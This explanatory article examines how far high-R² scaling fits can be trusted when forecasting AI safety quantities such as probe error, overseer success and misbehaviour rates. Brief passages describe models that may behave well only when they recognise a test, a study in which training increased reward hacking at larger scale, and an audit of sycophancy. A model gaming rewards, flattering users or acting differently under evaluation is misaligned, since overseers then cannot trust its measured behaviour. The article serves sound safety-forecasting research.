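# How much to trust high-correlation scaling fits when forecasting AI safety quantities

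## What is a scaling fit, and which safety quantities are forecast with one?

A scaling fit is a curve that researchers fit to measurements at several scales and then use to predict the value at another scale. In machine learning, "scale" usually means the number of parameters in a model (the numbers adjusted during training), the amount of training data, or compute (the amount of arithmetic done in training). Developers of large language models use these curves to plan expensive training runs from the results of small, cheap ones. Safety researchers use the same method to forecast quantities such as how well a monitor works or how often a model misbehaves.

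*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) gives a typical forecast, predicting how well a safety probe would work on a model before anyone had trained a probe for it. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, to flag a certain kind of content. This one was meant to distinguish false factual statements from true ones. Wu and Wei measured its error on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a million labelled examples for each. On a log-log plot, the points lay close to a straight line, and extending the line to 32 billion parameters gave an error of 0.065. The figure for a simpler probe design was 0.077. The simpler design does better when labels are scarce. Using a second curve for the effect of labels, Wu and Wei predicted that the two designs would perform equally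 well at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100.

That forecast extrapolated by only a little more than a doubling in size. Other forecasts of the same kind extrapolate a hundred times past their data, or cover future models of unspecified size.

### The line and its slope

On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as long as the step from 10 to 100 billion. Each factor of ten is a decade. A log-log plot has logarithmic axes in both directions, and a power law appears on it as a straight line:

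y = A·x^(−b)

Here x is the scale, y the measured quantity, A the value of y at x = 1, and b the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − b·log x, a line with slope −b. The formula has a minus sign because most early work studied errors, which fall as scale increases. A quantity that rises with scale has a negative b.

Suppose the exponent b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in scale then multiplies y by 10^(−0.3), or 0.501, which roughly halves it. A failure rate of 20% at 1 billion parameters becomes 10% at 10 billion and 5% at 100 billion. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives that halving y always takes 2^(1/b) times the scale. This multiplier is very sensitive to b, rising from 10 when b is 0.3 to 32 when b is 0.2 and 1,024 when b is 0.1. Wu and Wei found an exponent of 0.22 across all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. The error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters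 to 0.056 at 72 billion, and if the trend continued, halving it again would take a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters.

Many quantities cannot fall forever. Wrong labels and ambiguous questions leave some error that no amount of scale removes. The usual remedy is to add a floor E:

y = E + A·x^(−b)

*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling studies (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), describes the floor E as the error that would remain with infinite data and compute. With a floor, only the excess y − E follows a straight line on a log-log plot. The table continues the example above with the same exponent of 0.3, first without a floor and then with a floor of 4%.

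| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 12% |
| 100 billion | 5% | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 2.5% | 6% |

At 10 billion parameters the two columns are only two points apart. At a trillion the second figure is more than double the first.

A floor also depends on which axis varies. When Wu and Wei keep the model fixed and add labels, the probe error levels off at a floor. That floor is lower for larger models and follows a power law in model size. Error is also flat at the small end of the range, where a model has too little data to do better than a best guess. Zhao and Ren point out that a single exponent describes only the interval between this plateau and the floor.

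### Functional form and recipe

The functional form is the type of equation, such as a power law, a power law with a floor, a logarithm or an S-curve. The researcher chooses the form, and the data determine the values of A, b and E. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 described their trend with a power law, and the reasons for choosing a particular version ranged from intuition and earlier results to what data were available. Other forms suit other quantities. For example, accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the guessing rate and cannot pass 100%, so *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits an S-curve with a floor to benchmark accuracy.

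Most of the literature calls all of these curves scaling laws. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that "fits" may sometimes be more precise, since performance trends on narrow tasks can bend or even change direction as models grow. The more modest term "fits" seems right for safety quantities.

The recipe is everything that stays fixed while scale varies: architecture, data mixture, training method and evaluation. The best learning rate and batch size (how far and on how many examples the model adjusts at each step) change with model size, so a sensible recipe fixes a rule for choosing them. Such details can change a study's conclusions. Li and colleagues recount how two well-known studies of language-model loss, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, gave conflicting advice on how to divide compute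 between a larger model and more data. Later work traced most of the conflict to choices such as the learning-rate schedule and which parameters to count.

A scaling exponent is specific to a training recipe. Using the same probe and the same true-or-false task, Wu and Wei found that each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in the Ministral-3 family. A developer's next model often has new data and training methods as well as more parameters, and a fit against model size accounts only for the added parameters.

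### Finding the parameters, and going past the data

To fit a plain power law, a researcher takes logarithms of the scales and the measured values, then picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. This method is called least squares on logarithms, and a formula gives the line directly. Because the gaps are differences between logarithms, a prediction 10% too high counts the same whether the true error is 0.2 or 0.02. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) fits its line to every training run at every scale, while Wu and Wei first average three runs with different random seeds for each model. Papers commonly report how closely the line follows the points as R², which is 1 for a perfect match.

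This shortcut doesn't work when the curve has a floor, because the logarithm of E + A·x^(−b) is not a straight line in log x and no direct formula exists. A computer has to start from a guess at the parameters, adjust them until the mismatch stops shrinking, and try again from other guesses. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard version, from Hoffmann and colleagues, which fits five parameters (a floor, plus an amplitude and an exponent each for model size and data). It searches from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. It measures mismatch with the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one odd training run cannot pull the whole curve toward it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) instead uses ordinary squared gaps and a different search routine, having found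 the standard one less stable. None of these searches shows whether a quite different set of parameters would have matched the points nearly as well.

Interpolation predicts a value between measured scales, while extrapolation predicts one outside them. Most reasonable functional forms give similar answers between two measurements, because the data constrain the curve on both sides. Past the last measurement, the forecast also depends on the form continuing to hold and the recipe staying the same. Even if both do, the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the data. An exponent that is off by 0.1 puts the forecast off by about 26% after a tenfold increase in scale and by a factor of two after a thousandfold increase. Uncertainty about the curve's floor adds to this error.

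Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fit can extrapolate across and stay accurate. Tests of this can cover less than one order of magnitude. For example, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) checked its fits on models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

### The safety quantities

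The method was first developed for training loss. For a language model, this is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word-piece that came next. Training loss is unusually convenient to measure because it is averaged over a vast amount of text and the correct answer is the next word, so nobody has to judge the output. Safety forecasts deal with five other kinds of quantity.

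- **Reward model accuracy and gold reward.** A reward model learns from people's comparisons between pairs of answers to score new answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or select its outputs. Its accuracy is the share of fresh comparisons on which it prefers the answer that people preferred. Its own score is the proxy reward, and the gold reward is the score of a reference judge that stands in for what people want.
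- **An overseer's success rate.** The overseer is a person or a model, usually weaker than the system it watches, and its success rate is the share of cases it judges correctly or catches.
- **Evaluation awareness.** This is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which researchers measure from its activations or its answers. It matters because a model that recognises a test could behave well only there.
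- **Misbehaviour rates.** A misbehaviour rate is the share of prompts on which a model does some specified wrong thing, for instance how often it picks the one misaligned answer out of four in the questions of *Alignment Forecasting* (2026).
- **The chance of a rare failure.** This is the probability that at least one of a very large number of queries in real use draws out a harmful response.

The horizontal axis depends on the quantity being forecast. For evaluation awareness, it is usually model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots gold reward against the number of preference comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. For oversight success, the natural axis is the capability gap between the overseer and the system it watches. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites evidence that success falls as this gap grows. For rare failures, the axis is the number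 of queries, and Anthropic has extrapolated from about 900 queries to 90,000.

Most of these quantities lie between 0 and 1, so a power law that keeps rising will eventually predict impossible values. A misbehaviour rate of 20% that doubles with every tenfold increase in scale reaches 40%, then 80%, then 160%. One solution is to fit the remaining distance to the limit, as Wu and Wei do with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A plot of AUROC itself bends as AUROC nears 1, but their probe error, 1 − AUROC, follows a straight line on a log-log plot. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) instead fits a rising trend to the distance of AUROC from 0.5, which is harder to justify because that distance can never exceed 0.5. At the lower end, accuracy close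 to chance is mostly noise, so *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* excluded runs less than five percentage points above chance from its fits.

Gold reward is a judge's score, which need not have a natural zero. Adding a constant to every score keeps the ranking of answers the same but changes the slope on a log-log plot. Gold reward can also rise and then fall as a model optimises harder against the proxy. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) collects equations for gold reward that have this hump, which no single straight line can fit.

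The number of test items also affects how reliable a fit is. The evaluation-awareness study tested its probes on 400 prompts. With that many prompts, a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points, which is tolerable. A true misbehaviour rate of 1% gives four expected failures and a standard error of half the rate, which is large on a logarithmic axis. If no failures occur, the result cannot be plotted on that axis, because zero has no logarithm. Wu and Wei avoided this problem by using 36,000 test examples for each task. The number of models is often small too, with most comparisons across scale in Canale's review covering two to five sizes.

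Some of the quantities also depend on a judge. Gold reward is by definition a judge's score, and a judge has to decide whether a model's free-text answer counts as misbehaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the same learned evaluator selected the model versions that entered the fit and scored them, and the paper cautions against treating its high R² as evidence of a universal law. If a judge misses more as the systems it scores become more capable, the resulting curve could be smooth without tracking the intended quantity.

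### Why the forecasts matter

Developers choose many of a model's safeguards before the model exists. A safety probe needs fresh training for each new model, so they have to decide in advance how many labels to pay for and whether a probe will be good enough at all. They also make larger decisions in advance. In a safety framework published on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, a developer commits to stricter measures once its models pass certain capability thresholds. The developer also promises to use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute it would take to pass them. If that forecast is too high, the stricter measures will not be ready in time.

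A forecast can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested training methods that push a model towards consistent answers, using models that already had a known fault. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, 58% of the runs reduced reward hacking, which is exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the task. At 70 billion parameters, none did, and reward hacking increased. There were only about ten runs at the larger size, so the figure is rough. Still, a team that had tested only the smaller models would have expected the training to help.

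## What does a correlation near one on logarithmic axes show?

The R² that papers report for a scaling fit is closely related to the correlation coefficient r. On a log-log plot, let u be the logarithm of the scale and v the logarithm of the measured quantity, with averages ū and v̄. Then

r = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ(u − ū)² · Σ(v − v̄)² )

where each sum runs over all the points. If the points lie exactly on a rising line, r is 1. If they lie exactly on a falling line, r is −1, so for an error that shrinks with scale a correlation "near one" means an r near −1.

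R² comes from a comparison of two models, as Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 10* explains. One model predicts the average v̄ for every point. The other predicts v̂, the height of the fitted line at that point:

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

The gaps v − v̂ are the residuals. For a straight line fitted by least squares, this formula gives the square of r. An R² of 0.99 means that the squared residuals add up to 1% of the sum of squared gaps around a horizontal line at the mean.

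R² compares the fitted line with a horizontal line, which would mean that scale makes no difference. Hardly anyone who plots error against model size believes that, so fitting better than a horizontal line shows little. A forecast needs the slope to stay the same beyond the data, but R² doesn't compare the fit with a curve whose slope changes. R² also depends heavily on noise. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R Squared Useless* simulates data from a straight line with increasing noise, and R² collapses even though a straight line remains the right model. Harvard's *Fun with R2* quotes Arthur Goldberger's 1991 econometrics textbook on the converse: "a high R2 is not evidence in favor of the model".

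### Why a bend costs so little

A short calculation gives the price of curvature. Take a relation that bends gently on a log-log plot, so that its slope changes steadily from one end of the range to the other. Call the average slope m and the difference between the slopes at the two ends Δ. With many evenly spaced points and no noise, over a range of width w, the straight part of the trend contributes m²w²/12 to the variance of v. The bend contributes only Δ²w²/720. A straight-line fit therefore has

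R² = 1 / (1 + (Δ/m)²/60)

R² falls only slightly when a curve bends. If the slope doubles between the first point and the last, R² is still 0.993. Even a curve that starts out flat and steepens all the way has an R² of 0.94. Shortening the range raises R² further, because the slope of a smooth curve changes less over a shorter range. Halving the range roughly halves the change in slope, which cuts the gap between R² and 1 to about a quarter of its size.

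An invented example shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose the true error is 0.5 − 0.1·log10(x), which falls by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in x. A researcher measures it without noise at five points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from x = 1 to x = 100, and fits a power law. The fit is y = 0.508·x^(−0.111), with an r of −0.997 and an R² of 0.994. The table compares the fitted values with the true error at the five measured points and then beyond them.

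| x | True error | Fitted line | Truth relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.508 | −1.5% |
| 3.16 | 0.45 | 0.447 | +0.7% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.394 | +1.6% |
| 31.6 | 0.35 | 0.347 | +1.0% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.305 | −1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −15% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −45% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.14 | −100% |

Within the data, the line is always less than 2% off. A hundred times beyond the end of the data, it predicts nearly twice the true error, and at 100,000 it predicts 0.14 when the true error is zero. (The logarithmic curve also fails beyond that point, because it would give negative errors.) The true curve's slope on the log-log plot had already steepened by two thirds within the measured range, from 0.087 to 0.145, but this lowered R² by only 0.006.

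If the researcher had stopped at x = 10, again with five evenly spaced points, R² would have been 0.999. The forecast for x = 10,000 would have been 0.21, worse than the forecast from the wider range. A fit with a higher R² can therefore give a worse forecast of the same quantity.

The residuals show that a straight line is the wrong functional form. Their signs run minus, plus, plus, plus, minus, so the points form an arch over the line, and the measurements have no noise that could explain it. The forecasts come out too high because the last point lies below the line and the true curve is falling faster than the line there.

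A floor produces the opposite pattern. In the earlier table, the failure rate with a floor of 4% fell from 20% to 12% and then 8% as models grew from 1 to 100 billion parameters. A straight log-log line through those three values has an R² of 0.996, with both end points above the line and the middle one below. At 10 trillion parameters, the line predicts 3.1%, but the true rate is 5.0%. Underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the system turns out less safe than forecast.

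Noise in real measurements can easily hide either pattern. With 400 test items, an error rate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.024, or 6% of its value, while the largest residual in the invented example is 1.7%. A residual plot is still worth making, because it takes little effort and a clear arch is strong evidence against the line. With only five noisy points, though, the absence of an arch is very weak evidence for the line.

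### A bend that took hundreds of species to find

Biologists have argued for decades over a real case of this kind. In 1932 Max Kleiber reported that animals' resting metabolic rate, the rate at which they use energy when inactive and fasting, grows as body mass to the power 3/4. He based this on 13 measurements, which lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, examined two much larger collections of 391 and 619 species and found that the slope increases with mass.

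Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, in *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (2010), measured how much the relationship between metabolic rate and body mass curves on logarithmic axes, using data on 637 mammal species whose masses span six orders of magnitude. A straight line explained 95.8% of the variation in the logarithm of metabolic rate, and adding a squared term, which lets the line curve, raised that to 96.1%. Although R² barely rose, the evidence for the squared term was overwhelming, with a p-value below one in a billion, and the local slope rose from 0.57 among the smallest mammals to 0.87 among the largest. These slopes come from a fit to 447 of the species that also corrects for body temperature. Putting them into the formula above gives a loss in R² of 0.3 percentage points for the straight line, the same as the observed difference.

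Kolokotrones and colleagues had left the orca and the Asian elephant out of the fit, and only the curve predicted their metabolic rates correctly. The bend could also explain a long dispute in which some studies found an exponent of 2/3 and others 3/4. A straight line fitted to curved data has roughly the curve's slope at the average logged mass, so datasets with few large mammals gave lower exponents.

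That explanation may be incomplete. *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* reports signs of the same curvature in free-living mammals, but their average slope is near 2/3, even though their masses span a similar range. It is also unclear which equation is right. In *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, the sum of a term proportional to mass and a term proportional to mass to the power 2/3 fits the same 637 species as well as the squared term does. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes both the physical basis and the statistical validity of Kleiber's law as still in dispute. Data from 637 species spanning six orders of magnitude have not settled the form of the equation, so five or six language models spanning two orders of magnitude are unlikely to settle the form of a scaling fit.

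### When the choice of quantity inflates R²

R² can also be high because both axes include the same quantity. Earlier studies reported that the economic output of US cities grows as a power of population. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated the fit for 366 metropolitan areas and got an exponent of 1.12 with an R² of 0.96. When he divided output by population, R² fell to 0.24, even though the two fits are logically equivalent. If total output follows a power law with exponent 1.12, output per person must follow one with exponent 0.12.

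The fits to total output and to output per person had the same residuals, typically about 0.23 in natural logarithms, or roughly 26%. R² differed only because its denominator, the variance of the quantity being fitted, was larger for total output. Total output varies mostly because some cities contain more people than others. Shalizi calculated that R² for total output would have been 0.94 even if output per person had no connection with city size.

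A plot of the number of harmful responses against the number of test queries would have the same defect. A larger test produces more harmful responses even when the rate is constant, so the count would follow a steep, tight line. Plotting the rate instead would avoid this.

### Claimed power laws under test

The best-known critique of straight lines on log-log plots, *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), concerns a different kind of data, frequency distributions, which describe how common events of each size are. A power law there means that the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some minimum size. Researchers had often claimed such laws by drawing a line through a histogram on logarithmic axes.

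A correlation near one on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, as Shalizi's blog post *Speaking Truth to Power About Weblogs* (2004) shows. Shalizi plotted the share of political blogs that had at least a given number of incoming links. The plot is visibly curved, but a straight line through it has an R² of 0.898. He then drew 10,000 random numbers from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. This distribution is not a power law, and it bends steadily downwards on a log-log plot. The 5,112 values of at least 1 spanned four orders of magnitude, and a straight line fitted their distribution with an R² of 0.962. When he used the exact log-normal probabilities instead of the random sample, R² rose to 0.994.

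Clauset and colleagues replaced R² with two tests. They first fitted a power law by maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For the first test, they generated at least a thousand artificial data sets from that law, refitted each one, and measured the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and the fitted curve. They ruled out the power law if no more than 10% of the artificial sets had a gap at least as large as the real data's. The second test compared how probable the data were under the power law and under alternatives such as the log-normal, and checked whether the difference could be due to chance.

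They applied both tests to 24 data sets that had been proposed as examples of power laws. The first test ruled out a power law for seven of them. The table gives the overall verdicts.

| Support for a power law | Data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good: it fits, and no tested rival is plausible | 1 | word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: it fits, but so do rivals | 10 | city populations, deaths in wars |
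| Only with a cut-off | 10 | earthquakes, forest fires, solar flares |
| None | 3 | fortunes of the richest Americans |

A cut-off multiplies the power law by e^(−x/L), which makes events much larger than L exponentially rare.

In *Rah Power Laws*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that these results were resounding support for power laws. He pointed out that only three of the data sets had less than moderate support, and that no specific rival did significantly better even for those three. Hanson was answering Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter, who had written in *Science* that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws failed statistical testing.

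Hanson counts "only with a cut-off" as support, so by his standard 21 of the 24 power-law claims hold. Without the cut-off cases, 11 do. Shalizi's main objection in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) is to counting those cases, because Hanson wanted to use the power laws to judge the risk of enormous disasters, and a cut-off makes such disasters far rarer. Hanson accepted that this reduces worst-case fears. His standard is reasonable for describing events of the sizes already observed, but the stricter count is the relevant one for extrapolation, and ten of its 11 data sets also fit a rival form. Clauset and colleagues warn that forms that are indistinguishable within the data can give enormously different predictions for rare, large events.

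Much of this critique does not apply to scaling fits. In a scaling fit, the researcher chooses one variable and measures another that depends on it, and each point is a separate measurement. Least squares on logarithms is a legitimate method for such data. Shalizi used it for the city data, while noting that it is unreliable for distributions. The gap test above applies only to distributions, and the count of seven rejections in 24 does not indicate how often scaling fits are wrong. Forecasts of rare failures are a partial exception, because the worst of many queries depends on the tail of a distribution.

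Three lessons still apply to scaling fits. First, a power law gives a straight line on a log-log plot, but other relationships can look straight there too. Second, a low R² can be evidence against the line, but a high R² does little to distinguish it from the alternatives. Third, a test may fail to reject the power law because there is too little data. With about 100 observations or fewer, Clauset and colleagues typically could not reject it even for data they had drawn from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. Their method of simulating data from the fitted law also works for scaling fits, as long as the simulation reproduces the actual measurement noise.

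### The two-decade rule

A rule of thumb from the same debate is to consider a power law only if the data form a roughly straight line over at least two decades on both axes. This is harder to satisfy on the vertical axis. In the invented example, x covers two decades, but the error only falls from 0.5 to 0.3, less than a quarter of a decade. In the city data, output per person varies by a factor of 5.2, and Shalizi found that, with 366 cities, this range was too small to tell the competing curves apart.

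Few safety fits can meet this standard. Wu and Wei measured probe error across the Qwen2.5 family, over which model size spans 2.2 decades but error spans only half a decade. At their exponent of 0.22, model size would have to grow by about nine decades for error to fall by two. A shallower slope provides less evidence about the functional form over the same range of model sizes, so slowly improving quantities are especially hard to extrapolate.

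Meeting the two-decade rule doesn't guarantee a straight line either. The mammal data meet it easily and still bend, and so does the log-normal sample that scored 0.962. The threshold is a convention, best used as a reason to doubt fits that fall short of it.

### What a high R² does establish

Given enough points, a high R² rules out the possibility that the quantity is unrelated to scale over the measured range. It also limits how far the points stray from the line. The typical residual is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of v, or about 1.4% in the invented example. This residual is more useful than R² because it doesn't depend on the total change in the quantity.

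When the residuals are small compared with the change from each point to the next, the quantity moves in one direction throughout the measured range. A fit this tight supports interpolation even if the functional form is wrong. In the invented example, the power law predicts an error of 0.365 at x = 20, between two of the measured points, and the true value is 0.370.

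## How much do few points and a narrow range leave open?

Even if the quantity follows a power law, researchers still have to estimate the exponent from a handful of noisy measurements, and any error in it carries over into the forecast. For a straight-line fit, a textbook formula gives the size of the error in the exponent from R² and the number of points, which most papers report.

### The interval around a slope

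Write S for Σ(u − ū)², which measures how widely the logged scales spread around their average. The least-squares slope is m = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄)/S, and for a power law it equals −b. With n points, the typical scatter around the line is

s = √( Σ(v − v̂)² / (n − 2) )

The divisor is n − 2 because a line has two parameters, and any two points fit it perfectly. If the points scatter independently, and by the same amount at every scale, the slope has a standard error of s/√S. To bring in R², note that the squared residuals add up to 1 − R² of the total Σ(v − v̄)², while m²S makes up the remaining R² of it. Dividing one by the other gives

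standard error of m / |m| = √( (1/R² − 1) / (n − 2) )

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. That multiplier assumes the scatter is known, but here we have to estimate it from the fit's few residuals. Student's t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which rises steeply as n gets small.

| Points | R² | Relative standard error | t multiplier | 95% interval for the slope |
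|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 10.1% | 12.71 | ±128% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 10.1% | 4.30 | ±43% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5.8% | 3.18 | ±18% |
| 15 | 0.98 | 4.0% | 2.16 | ±9% |

Three points with an R² of 0.99 do not rule out a slope of zero. Three values of pure noise reach an R² of 0.99 or more about one time in sixteen. For the slope's 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, R² has to exceed 0.994. There may be good reasons to believe that the quantity falls with scale, but they have to come from other evidence.

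Most of the ±128% comes from estimating the scatter with only one residual degree of freedom. If repeated training runs had independently established the same scatter, the multiplier would drop to 1.96 and the interval to ±20%. Repeated runs at the same scale are therefore very useful, even though they don't widen the range of scales.

With five points at 0.99, the uncertainty is much smaller, but ±18% is still a lot for an exponent. An exponent estimated at 0.3 could be anything from 0.246 to 0.354, so halving the error could take anywhere from 7 to 17 times the scale.

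Range matters more than the number of points. For evenly spaced points with a given scatter, doubling the range halves the standard error of the slope, while getting the same gain at a fixed range takes about four times as many points. Take the five points in the table and squeeze them from two decades into one. With the same scatter, R² falls from 0.99 to 0.96 and the interval widens from ±18% to ±37%. (In the noiseless example of the previous section, a shorter range raised R², because there the misfit came from curvature.)

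### From the slope to the forecast

A prediction interval is the range expected to contain a new measurement. For a new model at logged scale u*, it is

v̂(u*) ± t·s·√( 1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)²/S )

Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new measurement, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope. Only the last term depends on u*. It grows as u* moves away from the average of the data, so the interval is narrowest at that average and already wider at the end of the measured range.

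Because v is a logarithm, the ends of the interval are the forecast multiplied and divided by the same factor. The table gives this factor for an exponent of 0.3 and evenly spaced points covering two orders of magnitude.

| Position of the forecast | 3 points, R² 0.99 | 5 points, R² 0.99 | 15 points, R² 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the data | 5.4 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| 1 decade beyond | 9.8 | 1.40 | 1.21 |
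| 2 decades beyond | 20 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| 3 decades beyond | 45 | 1.74 | 1.32 |

In the earlier example, a failure rate starts at 20% for a model with 1 billion parameters and halves with each tenfold increase in parameters. If the measurements stop at 100 billion, the fitted line predicts 1.3% at 10 trillion. With five points, the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 2.0%, which a developer could use, but with three points it runs from 0.06% to 26%.

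The factor depends on how far the forecast goes beyond the data, relative to the range of the data. With five points and equal scatter, a forecast one decade beyond a one-decade range has the same factor, 1.56, as a forecast two decades beyond a two-decade range.

The individual measurements also have very unequal influence. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write the forecast as a weighted sum of the logged measurements, where the weight of point j is

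h_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

For four evenly spaced scales and a forecast one step beyond the last, the weights on the measurements are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, from the smallest model to the largest. An error in measuring the largest model therefore carries over to the forecast in full, while an error in the second smallest has no effect. In the five-point example, a forecast two decades out gives the largest model a weight of 1.4, so measuring its failure rate 10% too high raises the forecast by 14%. The largest model is also the most expensive, and a team can often afford to train it only once.

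Many papers report a bootstrap interval instead. A bootstrap redraws the data points at random with replacement, refits the curve to each new sample and reports the spread of the results. This doesn't work well with three points, because the refits can produce only four different slopes. One comes from samples that contain all three points, and the other three come from samples that contain just two of them. Samples that repeat a single point have no slope. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes such an estimate as essentially degenerate and therefore uses four points for its error bar, which is only slightly better.

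Even with many points, a bootstrap of the fit omits part of a forecast's uncertainty. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it captures how much the fitted curve would vary across resamples of the data, but not how far a new observation might fall from the curve. The paper proposes measuring forecasting errors on existing runs instead. Its method sorts the runs by scale, fits the smallest 40%, predicts the rest, and records each error as a difference of logarithms. It then repeats this, moving the cutoff up by 5% each time, until the cutoff passes 85%. The spread of the errors gives the interval, and a 90% interval needs at least 19 errors. Because these errors all come from forecasts that stop at the largest existing run, they are a fair guide to the next step up in scale but a poor one to a model a thousand times larger.

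### Points that are not independent

The formulas above apply to independent data points. Points in scaling data often aren't independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

Zhao and Ren give the arithmetic for the simplest case, the average of several correlated measurements. If every pair in a group of k measurements has correlation ρ, the group is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of further measurements would bring the total above 2.

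A large evaluation can contain far fewer independent observations than responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in eight variants of Google's Gemini models. Its 8,830 responses come from only 350 prompts. Even a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt reduces the effective sample to about 1,716 and makes the original intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction in a clustered analysis, but the estimates were less precise than first stated.

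Unlike an average, a slope is not changed by an error that all the points share equally, because such an error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. If every model in a plot answers the same unusually hard prompts, for example, the slope may hardly change. An error that drifts along the range does tilt the line, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) produce errors of this kind. Researchers often plot many checkpoints from one run against the amount of training so far. Each checkpoint continues from the one before, with the same random seed and order of data, so a run that does slightly better than expected by chance at one checkpoint usually still does at the next. If the errors of neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, fading steadily with distance, a hundred checkpoints estimate a slope about as precisely as eleven independent points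 would. The checkpoints also follow one another smoothly, which raises R².

Because models from one family share a recipe, seven sizes of one family can estimate that family's slope quite well but count as only one observation about the slopes of other families. Wu and Wei's results for the Qwen3.5 and Ministral-3 families, on the same probe task, correspond to exponents of 0.40 and 0.10. An interval calculated within either family would not have indicated this fourfold difference.

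When the data include several model families, a regression can account for differences between them. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of how language models perform across many languages, fits accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count and gives each family its own intercept and slope. It notes that without those terms, the regression would treat correlated observations as independent and the intervals would be too narrow. This method has to estimate how much slopes vary between families, and two or three families are too few for that.

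### Near-equal fits with a floor

A floor adds a third parameter to the fit, and a lower floor with a smaller exponent can produce nearly the same curve over a narrow range. In the earlier example, the failure rate has a floor of 4% and an exponent of 0.3, which gives 20%, 12.0% and 8.0% at 1, 10 and 100 billion model parameters. A floor of 2% with an exponent of 0.24 gives 20%, 12.4% and 8.0%. With 400 test items, the standard error at 12% is 1.6 percentage points, so no realistic test would separate the two curves. But the first curve never reaches 4%, while the second reaches it at about 10 trillion parameters.

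Adding points helps less than the straight-line formula suggests. *M3* (2026), which trains a model of financial market activity, fits a floor, two amplitudes and two exponents to 20 losses from five model sizes and four amounts of data. One exponent is 0.379, with a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.510, so halving the part of the loss it describes could take anywhere from 4 to 15 times the resources. Even this interval assumes that the fitted formula is correct, and it leaves out variation between training runs because *M3* has only one run for each combination of model size and data.

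Mlodozeniec and Frei study the same trade-off on a larger scale. Many different parameter sets match the data almost equally well, which they call the Rashomon effect, a term they take from the statistician Leo Breiman. Their first demonstration uses ten synthetic points with 2% noise, covering four orders of magnitude of compute. Two fits of a power law with a floor have errors that differ by less than 0.12%, and both errors are within 1% of the lowest possible. When the fits are extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, they differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

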